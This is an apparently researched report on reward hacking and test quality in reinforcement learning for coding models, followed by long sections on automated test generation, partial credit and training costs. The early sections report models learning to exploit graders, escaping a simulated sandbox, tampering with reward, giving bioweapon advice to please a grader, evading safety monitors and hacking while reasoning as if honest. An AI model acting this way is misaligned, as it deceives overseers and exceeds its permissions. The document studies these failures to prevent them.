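A model trained on exploitable tasks might learn a narrow habit, such as checking the repository's history, or a much broader one, such as doing whatever a grader rewards. In November 2025 Anthropic reported evidence of a broad effect. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that learned to hack coding tasks from Anthropic's real training then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Anthropic had told the models about the possible hacks, either in the prompt or through documents used in earlier training.

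Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on competition problems whose grader had three planted flaws. Even when the prompt described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them, all four learned to do so under most training settings.

The wider effects were inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 65% on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but averaged only 12.8% over six tests of misbehaviour. The 120-billion-parameter model changed little when it learned the hacks from the prompt. Two models also behaved worse after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, so hacking itself can't account for the whole effect.

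Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes training a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 environments from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. Models had hacked these environments during training, or reviewers had found them hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked both internal and outside systems. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, to give advice on building biological weapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and the released models that Anthropic tested did not go as far in the cybersecurity simulations.

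The model still appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand. Training had apparently taught it to pursue the current task's reward by almost any means, without making it harmful in general. A safety test with no grader could therefore miss the problem.

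The experiment was an extreme case, because all 80 environments were exploitable. Another language model simulated the results of every command, so the tests may not match behaviour on real systems. The post compares the model with its earlier version and with released models. It doesn't mention a copy trained for just as long on sound environments, so more reinforcement learning of any kind might explain part of the change.

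Anthropic also suspected that flawed environments had contributed to real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. In September 2026, it published the results of a search for the origin of one behaviour involved, a tendency to explain away evidence that those systems were real. It found examples in training runs, but the behaviour did not become more common as training went on, and there was no single root cause. Exploitable environments can produce severe misbehaviour, but it is not known how much they contributed to these incidents.

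### How Anthropic repaired its environments

The August post also describes how Anthropic tried to keep such environments out of its normal training. It began building monitoring tools around the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to hack it had noticed only late in training. In February 2026 the tools were tracking a training run for Claude Mythos Preview when the model started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned this from environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments responsible.

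By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Software reviewed each one before and during training, but a person had to judge every flag, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix them or filter them out. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, required rewards and environments to follow a common specification, and asked the environments' owners to test and repair them. Repaired environments had to pass a new review before returning to training.

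During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The figure covers broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking, and it isn't limited to coding, so it can't be compared directly with the 22% of command-line tasks in the audit above. Anthropic hasn't said how much hacking declined afterwards.

Some human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. The monitors missed other flaws altogether. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. After the security incidents, it also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

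### Isolation, solvability checks and review

Isolation is the most direct defence against copied fixes. Liu and colleagues delete the later history when they prepare each sandbox and block outgoing network traffic, in both training and evaluation. A few tasks can't be graded without the network. After excluding those and a few with unrelated defects, they were left with 483 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Isolation doesn't prevent other kinds of hack, so a developer has to protect the tests and the grader separately. A model that has already learned to search for fixes may also keep searching, as Gui's results show, although it won't find them in a sealed environment.

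Solvability checks remove tasks that a model can pass only by hacking. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every security challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline. Running the reference solution, as is usual for coding tasks, serves the same purpose if done in the isolated sandbox that the model will use, but it doesn't reveal tests that are too strict.

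A developer could also let the model report a broken task, which worked well for OpenAI's models in ImpossibleBench. But a pass-or-fail reward would give a report 0, like any other failure, so training would not encourage it. If the developer rewarded reports it couldn't check, the model could collect the reward by declaring every hard task broken.

Reviewing the model's attempts can catch hacks that the other measures miss, but it is unreliable on large code bases. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for hacks, and the models caught 86% to 89% on competition problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. In one missed case, the task was to stop a Django component from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent gave the outdated name priority and described this as backward compatibility, and the Claude model reviewing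 the attempt accepted the explanation.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is exploiting the tests. Golechha and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model made some models hack while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. Punishing every hack a monitor catches could also teach a model to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid giving models that incentive.

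## Generating tests automatically

Codeforces and similar contest sites publish their problems and many of the programs that solved them, but they keep most of their tests private. Developers who train models on these problems have to make new tests, and writing them by hand for tens of thousands of problems would take too much work. The first large collections automated the job crudely. CodeContests (2022) randomly changed existing inputs, and the results often broke the problem's rules. TACO (2023) had a language model write the inputs directly. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) points out that a model can't write out a graph with a million vertices this way, so the tests accept programs that give correct answers but run far too slowly.

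More recent methods have the model write programs that generate the tests. Contest problems suit this better than the repository tasks that *SWE-ABS* strengthened, because a contest problem may come with dozens of correct programs by different people and with wrong ones that the site has rejected, while a repository task usually comes with one known fix.

### From known solutions to a test suite

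One Codeforces problem gives two whole numbers, *n* and *m*, where *n* ≤ *m* ≤ 500 million. The program must print the smallest number of multiplications by 2 or 3 that turns *n* into *m*, or −1 if this is impossible. For 120 and 51,840, the answer is 7, because 51,840 = 120 × 2⁴ × 3³. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to illustrate its pipeline, in which GPT-4o writes the necessary programs at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

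GPT-4o writes *generators*, programs that produce test inputs. If a generator picked both numbers at random, the answer would nearly always be −1, and a program that printed −1 every time would pass. So GPT-4o writes one generator for each kind of answer. One multiplies *n* by a random series of 2s and 3s to get *m*, and the other picks an *m* that *n* doesn't divide. GPT-4o also lists flawed programs that a contestant might submit and writes generators to defeat them. A program that tries every sequence of multiplications can be fast enough when *m* is close to *n*, so one generator picks an *n* of at most 5 and an *m* of at least 400 million. Another makes the two numbers equal, which is an easy case to forget.

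Generators can produce invalid inputs, so before writing a generator, GPT-4o writes a *validator*, a program that checks each input against the rules in the problem statement. An input that breaks the rules can crash a correct program or make its output meaningless. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. In their pipeline, the model that wrote the generator receives the validator's error message and corrects the generator.

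A validator can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues run each one on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which exposes a validator that is too strict but not one that overlooks a rule. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to catch both kinds of error. A model writes 10 valid inputs, 30 that barely break a rule, and three candidate validators, and the pipeline keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. But the model also labels the inputs, so the chosen validator can still miss a rule that the model overlooked.

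The expected outputs come from running known solutions on the valid inputs. He et al. run up to eight human-written programs per problem and accept the outputs if two of the programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang et al., 2025) doesn't use a validator. It runs two known solutions and keeps only the inputs on which both give the same output, because correct programs often behave differently on an input that breaks the rules. This also removes valid inputs on which the two programs give different correct answers.

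Problems with several right answers need a special judge, which these pipelines call a *checker*. In work by He and colleagues, 25.4% of problems needed one. Checkers are probably the weakest part of these pipelines. Fu and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 such problems and counted a checker as valid if it gave the right result on more than 95 of 100 tests. Only 334 qualified. After a model reviewed and repaired the code, 426 did, which left about two in five problems without a valid checker.

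Finally, the developer runs the suite on programs that the contest site has already judged. Wang and colleagues used 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems, which took more than 300 million program runs. In the original CodeContests, over 4,000 of these problems had tests that rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. A model trained on those problems would earn almost no reward whatever it wrote. The new tests nearly doubled the number of problems on which the suite accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. A version with only 25 tests per problem, a quarter of the original number, still had over 80% more such problems than the original, so the gain did not come from adding more tests.

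Of the 47,100 problems that He and colleagues collected, 32,500 had at least one known solution and used ordinary text input and output. The team obtained tests for 26,600 of these. For 6.6% of the 32,500, every supposedly correct program turned out to be wrong. For another 5.9%, the requirement that programs agree removed all the outputs, and for 3.7%, GPT-4o produced no valid input.

### Why random inputs are not enough

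Programs written by language models often fail because they are too slow. He et al. found that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of people's wrong programs. A large random input may not expose a slow program. In one problem, the program must add up the distance from each node of a tree to the root. A slow program walks from each node to the root separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical walk is about a dozen steps, so the program takes roughly a million steps and finishes easily. If the tree is a single chain, the same program takes about five billion steps.

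He et al. measured what each kind of test input adds, using programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. When the suite contained only inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, 42.4% of the programs that passed were correct. Adding random generators and a generator for each kind of answer raised the share to 64.7%, and adding generators aimed at flawed programs raised it to 79.2%. Over the same steps, the share of correct programs that the suite accepted fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.7%.

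The full suite's figure was 93.2% for programs by GPT-4o, which writes correct programs more often. For human submissions it was 79.1%, slightly worse than the 81.5% for TACO's tests, but the new tests accepted 93.0% of the correct programs, while TACO's accepted only 80.8%.

### Comparing the suites

Two studies each ran several test suites on the same programs. Zhou and colleagues used 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 problems, and the table gives its results for the 1,000 that have a single right answer.

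| Tests | True-positive / true-negative rate, Zhou and colleagues | True-positive / true-negative rate, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% / 92.3% | 99.0% / 76.3% |
| TACO | 73.1% / 88.5% | 96.5% / 83.7% |
| HardTestGen | 74.2% / 87.9% | 98.3% / 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% / 91.4% | 96.0% / 85.7% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% / 96.3% | – |
| CodeHacker | – | 95.9% / 96.3% |

The two columns show very different results for the same tests, partly because Shi and colleagues first removed every input that their own validator rejected, which was 28.6% of the inputs in CodeContests. Without those inputs, the suite accepted nearly all correct programs but caught fewer wrong ones. The invalid inputs had made both correct and wrong programs fail, so the 92.3% in the first column overstates how well the original tests detect real errors.

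Invalid inputs can't explain the gap for CodeContests+, because Shi and colleagues removed only 0.3% of its inputs. They also tested only C++ programs, copied Codeforces's compiler settings, and used different problems. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most. A developer who takes a ready-made suite should measure its true-positive rate on the machines used for grading.

AutoCode has the best results in the first column, though its developers also ran the comparison. In a separate experiment on 720 recent Codeforces problems, they report 98.7% agreement with the official verdicts, which their abstract compares with under 81% for HardTestGen. This comparison is unfair because the HardTestGen figure comes from the 7,538 older problems, where AutoCode reached 91.1%. The newer experiment also used a stronger model to write the tests and graded programs written by models instead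 of people.

Fu and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 91.4% and a true-negative rate of 87.8% for their tests, but these figures are hard to interpret. They labelled a program correct if it passed the problem's public tests, the generated tests from CodeContests and their own new tests. By that rule, every program labelled correct passes the new tests, so the true-positive rate should be 100%. The reported rate must reflect a different calculation or test results that changed between runs. The rule also labels a faulty program correct if all three sets of tests miss its fault.

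### Tests aimed at particular mistakes

During some Codeforces contests, participants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input on which it fails. CodeHacker automates this. A language model looks for weaknesses in the code of a wrong submission that the existing tests accept. The model can run the code on small inputs to check for a suspected weakness, and can calculate whether a number will overflow or a loop will take too long. It then writes a program to generate the full-sized input. A hack counts only if the input is valid, a known solution handles it correctly and the submission fails on it.

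Finding such inputs takes a lot of reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of its targets, but only 23.8% with its reasoning mode off. Adding the successful hacks to CodeContests+ raised the true-negative rate from about 85% to 96% and lowered the true-positive rate by about 0.2 points. Shi and colleagues argue that this small drop is an improvement, because the hacks expose bugs that the official tests missed. They had experts check 600 of the hacks, and all were valid.

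The 96% figure may not hold for wrong programs that the tester has never seen. It will be too high if it includes the submissions that the hacks were designed to break. The method is also not fully automatic, since experts had to repair the validator or checker in up to 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustTests, a pipeline that generates its own faulty programs instead of relying on a stock of wrong submissions. A model writes many programs for a problem, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. It then prompts a model for inputs that would expose these nearly correct programs, and discards any test that they all pass. Many of the remaining tests catch exactly the same programs, so the pipeline groups tests by which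 programs they catch and picks some from each group.

Every faulty program in this pool fails at least one existing test, so the pool excludes wrong programs that pass them all, which are the ones that do harm in training. The new tests may still catch such programs by chance, because they cover more kinds of mistake, but CodeHacker searches for these programs directly.

The validators in RobustTests rejected about 30% of the new tests, but when the researchers inspected the rest by hand, about 10% were still invalid. An invalid test doesn't always fail a correct program, because the expected output comes from a known solution and another program may well produce the same output. But the reward requires passing all of the tests, around 40 per problem, so a single invalid test is enough to reject every correct program that produces a different output on it.

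### What harsher tests cost

A stricter test suite fails more programs that were labeled correct, and someone has to decide whether the test or the label is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a paper from Meta, deals with this problem on a large scale. The researchers wanted to reward programs for speed as well as correctness, but the original CodeContests tests ran for only 0.088 seconds on average, too short to time reliably. A model wrote 10 input generators for each problem, and the researchers drew 15 inputs from each generator and kept those on which human solutions agreed. This added 430,215 correctness tests and 352,740 large inputs meant to take longer to run.

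When a program that the contest site had accepted fails a new test, it may be because the test is invalid, the site accepted a wrong program, or the problem is unsuitable for automatic grading. The researchers removed tests that caused too many crashes or timeouts, relabelled programs whose labels conflicted with the remaining tests, and dropped problems that had few correct programs left or too many mislabelled ones. Their final collection, DMC-Optim, has 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems, or 22%. Only 1,302 of these had programs whose running times varied enough to compare them by speed.

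Relabelling can also hide mistakes in the new tests. If a test wrongly rejects a correct program and the developer then relabels that program as incorrect, the error disappears from the statistics and the suite appears more accurate than it is. Requiring human solutions to agree on every input reduces this risk, but the safest check is a set of programs whose labels the developer never changes.

Large inputs also slow down training. On the training problems, the slowest 1% of the new speed tests took more than 3.7 seconds each, compared with 0.46 seconds for the original tests. When each training step runs hundreds of programs on dozens of tests each, slow tests make the step take longer or require more machines.

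### Effects on training

Four of the studies trained one copy of a model with their new tests and another with older tests, then measured both on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| New tests | Older tests | Model | With older tests | With new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ (medium problems) | CodeContests | Qwen2.5-32B | 78.6 | 81.2 |
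| CodeContests+ (hard problems) | CodeContests | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| HardTestGen | TACO | Qwen3-4B | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Klear-CodeTest | TACO | Qwen3-4B | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| RobustTests | CodeContests+ | Qwen3-32B | 65.4 | 67.8 |

The new tests did better in all five comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The two Qwen3-4B rows differ so much because He and colleagues used only 105 of the problems and required solutions in C++. Each study gives one score per set of tests, and repeated runs in the SWE-Gym experiments varied by a point or two, so no single row is strong evidence. Five results in the same direction are more convincing, although the first two come from the same pair of models, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that worked.

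In He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B solved 38.5% of the problems in one attempt before training. Training with TACO's older tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with the new tests raised it from 38.5% by less than a point. The difference was clearer when the model had ten attempts at each problem, as it solved 64.8% of them after training with the new tests and 57.1% after training with TACO's. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found that training with TACO's tests improved the same model by 3.2 points, from 54.1%. They chose 3,000 training problems separately for each set of tests, so some of their tests' 1.8-point gain over TACO's may come from the different problems.

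The RobustTests result in the table uses the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the 68.4% that the model reached with a small amount of partial credit for programs that pass some of the tests. They also trained the model with their own versions of two other kinds of test. Tests that a model wrote directly gave 65.8%, and tests made by the HardTestGen method gave 65.3%, both about the same as CodeContests+. Generators and validators therefore made no visible difference in that experiment, although He and colleagues had found that generators catch many more wrong programs. Zhang and colleagues capped every suite at about 40 tests per problem, which may have removed some of the advantage of methods that can produce hundreds.

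Shi and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B also did best after training on tests that included successful hacks. It solved the largest share of problems within five attempts at each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard). Zhou and colleagues found that AutoCode's tests were the most accurate in their comparison, but they did not train a model on those tests and so did not measure their effect on training.

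### When no correct solution is known

All these pipelines get their expected outputs from a trusted program. Many problems have no such program, including about a third of those that He and colleagues first collected. A model can still write generators and validators for these problems, because checking that an input obeys the rules is usually much easier than solving the problem. The expected outputs are harder to produce because the model has to work them out itself.

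Grading becomes circular when a model writes the tests for its own program. Suppose a problem asks whether a positive whole number is the sum of two positive even numbers. The answer is yes for every even number except 2, which can only be split into 1 + 1 or 2 + 0. A model that overlooks the exception will write a program that answers "yes" for every even number. If it then writes a test for the input 2, the expected output will probably be "yes" too, so its wrong program will pass and a correct program will fail.

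A self-written test is more useful when the model's mistakes in the program and the test are independent. Suppose the model overlooks an exception in the problem statement 20% of the time. If it does so independently in the program and the test, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so about 94% of passing programs are correct. If the model instead reads a given problem statement the same way every time, the program and the test are always right or wrong together. Every program then passes, and 80% are correct, the same share as without the test.

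Writing a second, slow but simple program can make the mistakes more independent. For a scheduling problem, it might try every possible order and keep the best. It is too slow to submit, but on small inputs it can supply the expected outputs for testing a faster program. Zhou and colleagues use this check on problems that a model has invented. They keep a problem only if its fast and slow solutions agree, which raises the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%. The check catches mistakes in a clever algorithm, but if the model has misunderstood the problem, both programs will solve the wrong problem. It also can't show that the fast program is right on large inputs, where the slow one doesn't finish.

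### Training a model to write tests

Another approach is to train a model to write better tests by rewarding each test it writes. A good test has the right expected output and catches wrong programs. Rewarding only one of these properties leads to useless tests. If the reward depends only on whether the expected output is right, the model can write trivial tests, such as sorting an empty list. If it depends only on how many wrong programs fail, the model can give an impossible expected output, which makes every program fail.

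*ATGen* (2025) rewards a test both for specifying the correct output and for exposing a faulty program. A second model keeps producing faulty programs that the current test writer misses, so the targets get harder as the test writer improves. With a fixed collection of programs, the test writer would have nothing more to learn once it could catch them all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues pursue the same two goals in their Test Cases Scaling method, which divides the training into two stages.

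*CURE* (2025) trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes several of each, and the trainer runs every program on every new test. The trainer rewards programs for passing the tests that came with the problem, and uses those same tests to label each program correct or wrong. If a new test accepts all the correct programs, it earns a point for each wrong one it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each wrong one it accepts.

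Suppose the model writes eight programs, three of them correct. A test that accepts those three and rejects four of the five wrong ones earns 4 points. A trivial test that all eight pass earns 0, and so does a test with an impossible expected output, which all eight fail. Training makes these two tests less likely only if other tests in the group earn points, because the two then score below the average.

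After this training, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were 5.3% more accurate at writing programs. Accuracy rose by 9.0% when the models wrote several programs and used their own tests to choose among them, which is more direct evidence that the tests had improved.

CURE needs no reference solution, but it needs existing tests and inherits their gaps. If those tests accept a wrong program, the trainer labels that program correct. The trainer then treats a new test that rightly rejects the program as mistaken, and gives it no reward for the other faults it exposes. The model therefore learns to write tests with the same gaps. Training a test writer can extend the knowledge in trusted tests to new problems, but it still requires trusted tests or solutions at the start.

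### Rewards from agreement among samples

Without trusted tests, a developer can still compare the model's programs with one another. If a valid input has only one right answer, correct programs all give the same output, while wrong programs may fail in different ways. *CodeT* (2022) used this to choose among finished programs. It grouped programs that passed the same model-written tests and favoured groups with many programs and many tests. This raised the accuracy of an early OpenAI coding model on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%.

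The same idea can provide a training reward. The model writes eight programs, the trainer runs them on generated inputs, and the programs that give the most common outputs get a reward of 1. If three programs are correct and the other five all give different outputs, the correct three get the reward. If the five share a mistake, they get it instead. GRPO then gives each of them an advantage of +0.77 and each correct program −1.29, so training makes the mistake more common and the correct solution rarer.

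As training continues, the model can learn to exploit the reward for agreement. A program that ignores its input and prints 0 agrees with every other program that does the same. If all eight samples do this, they all earn 1, and GRPO cannot move the model back. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse in mathematics, where the reward was agreement with the most common answer. Accuracy rose at first, but after longer training the model learned to give the same answer regardless of the question.

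Agreement between programs is much safer as a filter on existing programs than as a training reward. The human programs that He and colleagues compared came from contestants who were trying to solve the problem and gained nothing by matching each other. A model rewarded for agreement does benefit from matching, so as it trains, agreement among its programs becomes weaker evidence that they are correct.

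## How the need for tests limits the scale of training

A training task needs the right difficulty as well as accurate tests. Under GRPO, the model learns from a task only when some of its attempts pass and others fail. As the model improves, it begins to pass some tasks on every attempt, and the developer has to find harder ones that a program can still grade.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

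Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt and makes *G* independent attempts. All of them pass with probability *p*^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^G, so the probability of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The table gives this probability for groups of eight. The last column is eight divided by the probability, which is the average number of attempts needed to get one mixed group.

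| Chance of solving the task | Chance of a mixed group | Attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

A task that the model nearly always solves wastes as many attempts as one that it almost never solves. Larger groups don't reduce this waste. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, using a group of 64 attempts raises the chance of a mixed group to 47%, but splitting the same 64 attempts into eight groups of eight would give 0.62 mixed groups on average.

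Developers look for tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not all. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would still include some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, because the model may become able to solve them later in training, and would drop a task once its pass rate reached around 70%. At that rate, about 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures, so dropping these tasks sacrifices usable ones to make room for harder ones.

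### Mastered tasks and forgetting

As a model learns, fewer tasks in a fixed collection remain useful for training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on their 7,500 selected tasks and permanently removed a task once the model passed it in all eight attempts of a group. By step 450 they had removed 48% of the tasks. The average reward on the remaining tasks fell from 0.44 at step 250 to 0.26 at step 450.

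This rule can retire a task that the model has not mastered, since a model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of passing all eight attempts. To see how often this happened, Liu and colleagues retested the model from step 350 on 900 retired tasks, 300 from each of their three sources. Its average reward was 0.95 to 0.97, depending on the source, so it had mastered most of them. The model from step 500 averaged only about 0.85 on the same tasks, because it was forgetting tasks that it no longer practised.

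A developer who watched only the training reward would have kept training the model as it got worse. Between steps 250 and 450, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 64.2% to 55.6%, while its average reward fell only from 0.636 to 0.614. Liu and colleagues counted every retired task as solved when calculating this average, because otherwise it would fall whenever an easy task left the collection.

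Some of the lost reward came from badly formatted output, which earned −1 in this setup. On tasks from one source, badly formatted attempts rose from 3 to 28 in 1,200. If the 25 extra attempts would all otherwise have passed, they account for about two-fifths of the drop on those tasks.

With the same tasks and settings, almost as many tasks were retired for the larger Qwen3.5-9B, but its reward on them fell by less than 0.01. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model didn't have the capacity to keep old skills while learning the remaining hard tasks. They ran this comparison once per model, so it doesn't show at what size forgetting stops being a problem. A developer could bring retired tasks back from time to time, but this would use attempts on groups that mostly pass.

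### Why partial credit doesn't reliably help

Partial credit seems like an easy way to let the model learn from hard tasks that it never fully solves. A reward equal to the share of tests passed would be higher for a program that passes 60% of the tests than for one that passes 30%.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compared the two rewards on competition problems. It trained three models for 768 steps, and one of them again with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of unseen problems that each model solved.

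| Model and method | One attempt: pass-or-fail | One attempt: partial credit | 16 attempts: pass-or-fail | 16 attempts: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first pair of runs, partial credit sped up early progress, but the advantage disappeared by the end. Giving more weight to harder tests didn't help, and neither did switching to pass-or-fail after 256 steps.

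A shortage of intermediate scores doesn't explain this. In groups where rewards differed, 47% of the programs scored between 0 and 1. To test whether those scores moved the model towards a correct program, the researchers took 392 tasks on which every program in the group had failed at least one test, and had a stronger model find a correct solution to each. One small update based on partial credit left the likelihood of the correct solution almost unchanged. When they added a correct program to the group, the same kind of update made the solution clearly more likely.

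The updates largely cancel out because the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. In one problem, the program must produce a table in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in a given grid, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each entry in turn. The numbers became enormous and the program ran out of time, but it passed 84% of the tests. Another program used a workable method and needed only a small repair to fix a logical error, but it passed fewer tests. Partial credit rewarded the first program and penalized the second.

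A language model sorted the failed programs in these groups into near misses and programs with an unsuitable approach. In 225 of the 392 groups (57%), partial credit raised the probability of at least one program with an unsuitable approach and lowered that of at least one near miss. GRPO can make this worse. If seven programs pass 50% of the tests and the eighth passes 52%, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct program in the group.

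The one-attempt scores mostly differ very little, so the study is better evidence that partial credit makes no reliable difference than that partial credit does harm. The study also covers only small models. The small gain from partial credit in the RobustTests experiments is well within normal variation between runs.

Most of the tests in a typical SWE-bench repository task already pass before the fix, so if credit depended on the share of tests passed, a patch that changes nothing would get more than 90% of it. A developer would have to count only the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, and most tasks have just one.

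### What an attempt costs

Each attempt at a repository task needs a sandbox for as long as the model is working, even while it is generating text between commands. Liu and colleagues kept up to 252 sandboxes running at once. Each could use up to four processor cores and 16 GiB of memory, but they rarely needed that much at the same moment. In a ten-minute sample with more than 200 attempts running, the sandboxes together used at most about 50 of the machine's 176 available cores. The machine also held the graphics processors for training, so the sandboxes cost almost nothing extra.

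Developers without spare capacity must rent it, and the cost depends heavily on how they do so. Liu and colleagues calculated that 252 sandboxes for a 500-step run, which took about 70 hours, would cost $1,709 on shared Amazon servers. On seven commercial sandbox services, reserving the full four cores and 16 GiB for every sandbox would cost between $3,524 and $14,718. Some of these services charge less for idle sandboxes, so the actual cost could be lower.

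Waiting for attempts to finish can cost more than running the sandboxes. The trainer can't use a group of attempts until the slowest one has finished, and one overloaded server can delay many groups. Liu and colleagues ran six copies of the model to generate attempts, and at one point one copy was handling 186 requests while the others had 8 each. Spreading the work evenly cut the time per training step from 22 minutes to 11.6.

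*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a much larger run. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, with an average length of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. The average duration of an attempt varied 66-fold among 25 sources of tasks. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, Xiaomi paused them once enough others had finished to fill a batch, then resumed them after updating the model. The model had to reprocess everything it had already written in those attempts, because its weights had changed.

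Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. For the larger model, generating attempts took 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. The grading share covers a model that judges the attempts. The cost of running tests falls under generation, because the tests run as part of each attempt. Over the 30 steps in the report, the total comes to about $55 for each group of 16 attempts that entered training, though about a third of the tasks were not coding tasks. The $55 includes the cost of groups that Xiaomi discarded because every attempt passed or every attempt failed, which left the model nothing to learn from.

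Somebody also has to build each environment before the first attempt at a task. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) used AI agents to do this for 1,000 tasks in ten programming languages. The agents averaged about an hour per environment, and only 38.4% of the environments ended up with working fail-to-pass tests. They therefore worked about 2.6 hours for each usable task, compared with almost six for SWE-Factory, the strongest earlier system tested.

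### Work that has no ready test

A test can check what a program does, but developers also care whether other people can understand and extend the code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs. A pass-or-fail reward gives all of these solutions the same score, so it does not steer training towards the better ones.

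Training on tests alone can make the code worse. Xiaomi reviewed patches the way a project's maintainer would and found that, as training went on, models trained only to pass tests increasingly added code for compatibility problems that might not exist, suppressed errors instead of dealing with them and loosened checks on input. Each of these changes can make a patch slightly more likely to pass a hidden test, and no test penalizes the extra code. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass.

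Interfaces are even harder to test. A test can confirm that a button exists and opens the right page, but not that a user will find it or that the layout looks good. For tasks like these, Xiaomi had a model compare the finished designs. Xiaomi could not find reliable rewards for some other work, including long game-development projects and scientific research, so it trained separate models on example solutions and then trained MiMo to imitate those models. This avoids the need for a test, but somebody has to produce good examples first.

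The lack of tests affects which skills improve. Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's training run. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Long projects can have tests, but writing and validating them takes a lot of work. In its February 2026 progress report, METR said that most of its original evaluation tasks took people eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones as models improved. By November, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR builds tasks to measure models, but a developer who wants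 training tasks that long has the same problem. Having one person solve a 27-hour task, just to confirm that it can be solved, takes more than three working days.

A longer task also gives the model less feedback per dollar, because it still gets only a single pass or fail for what may be a day's work.

### What developers pay for tasks

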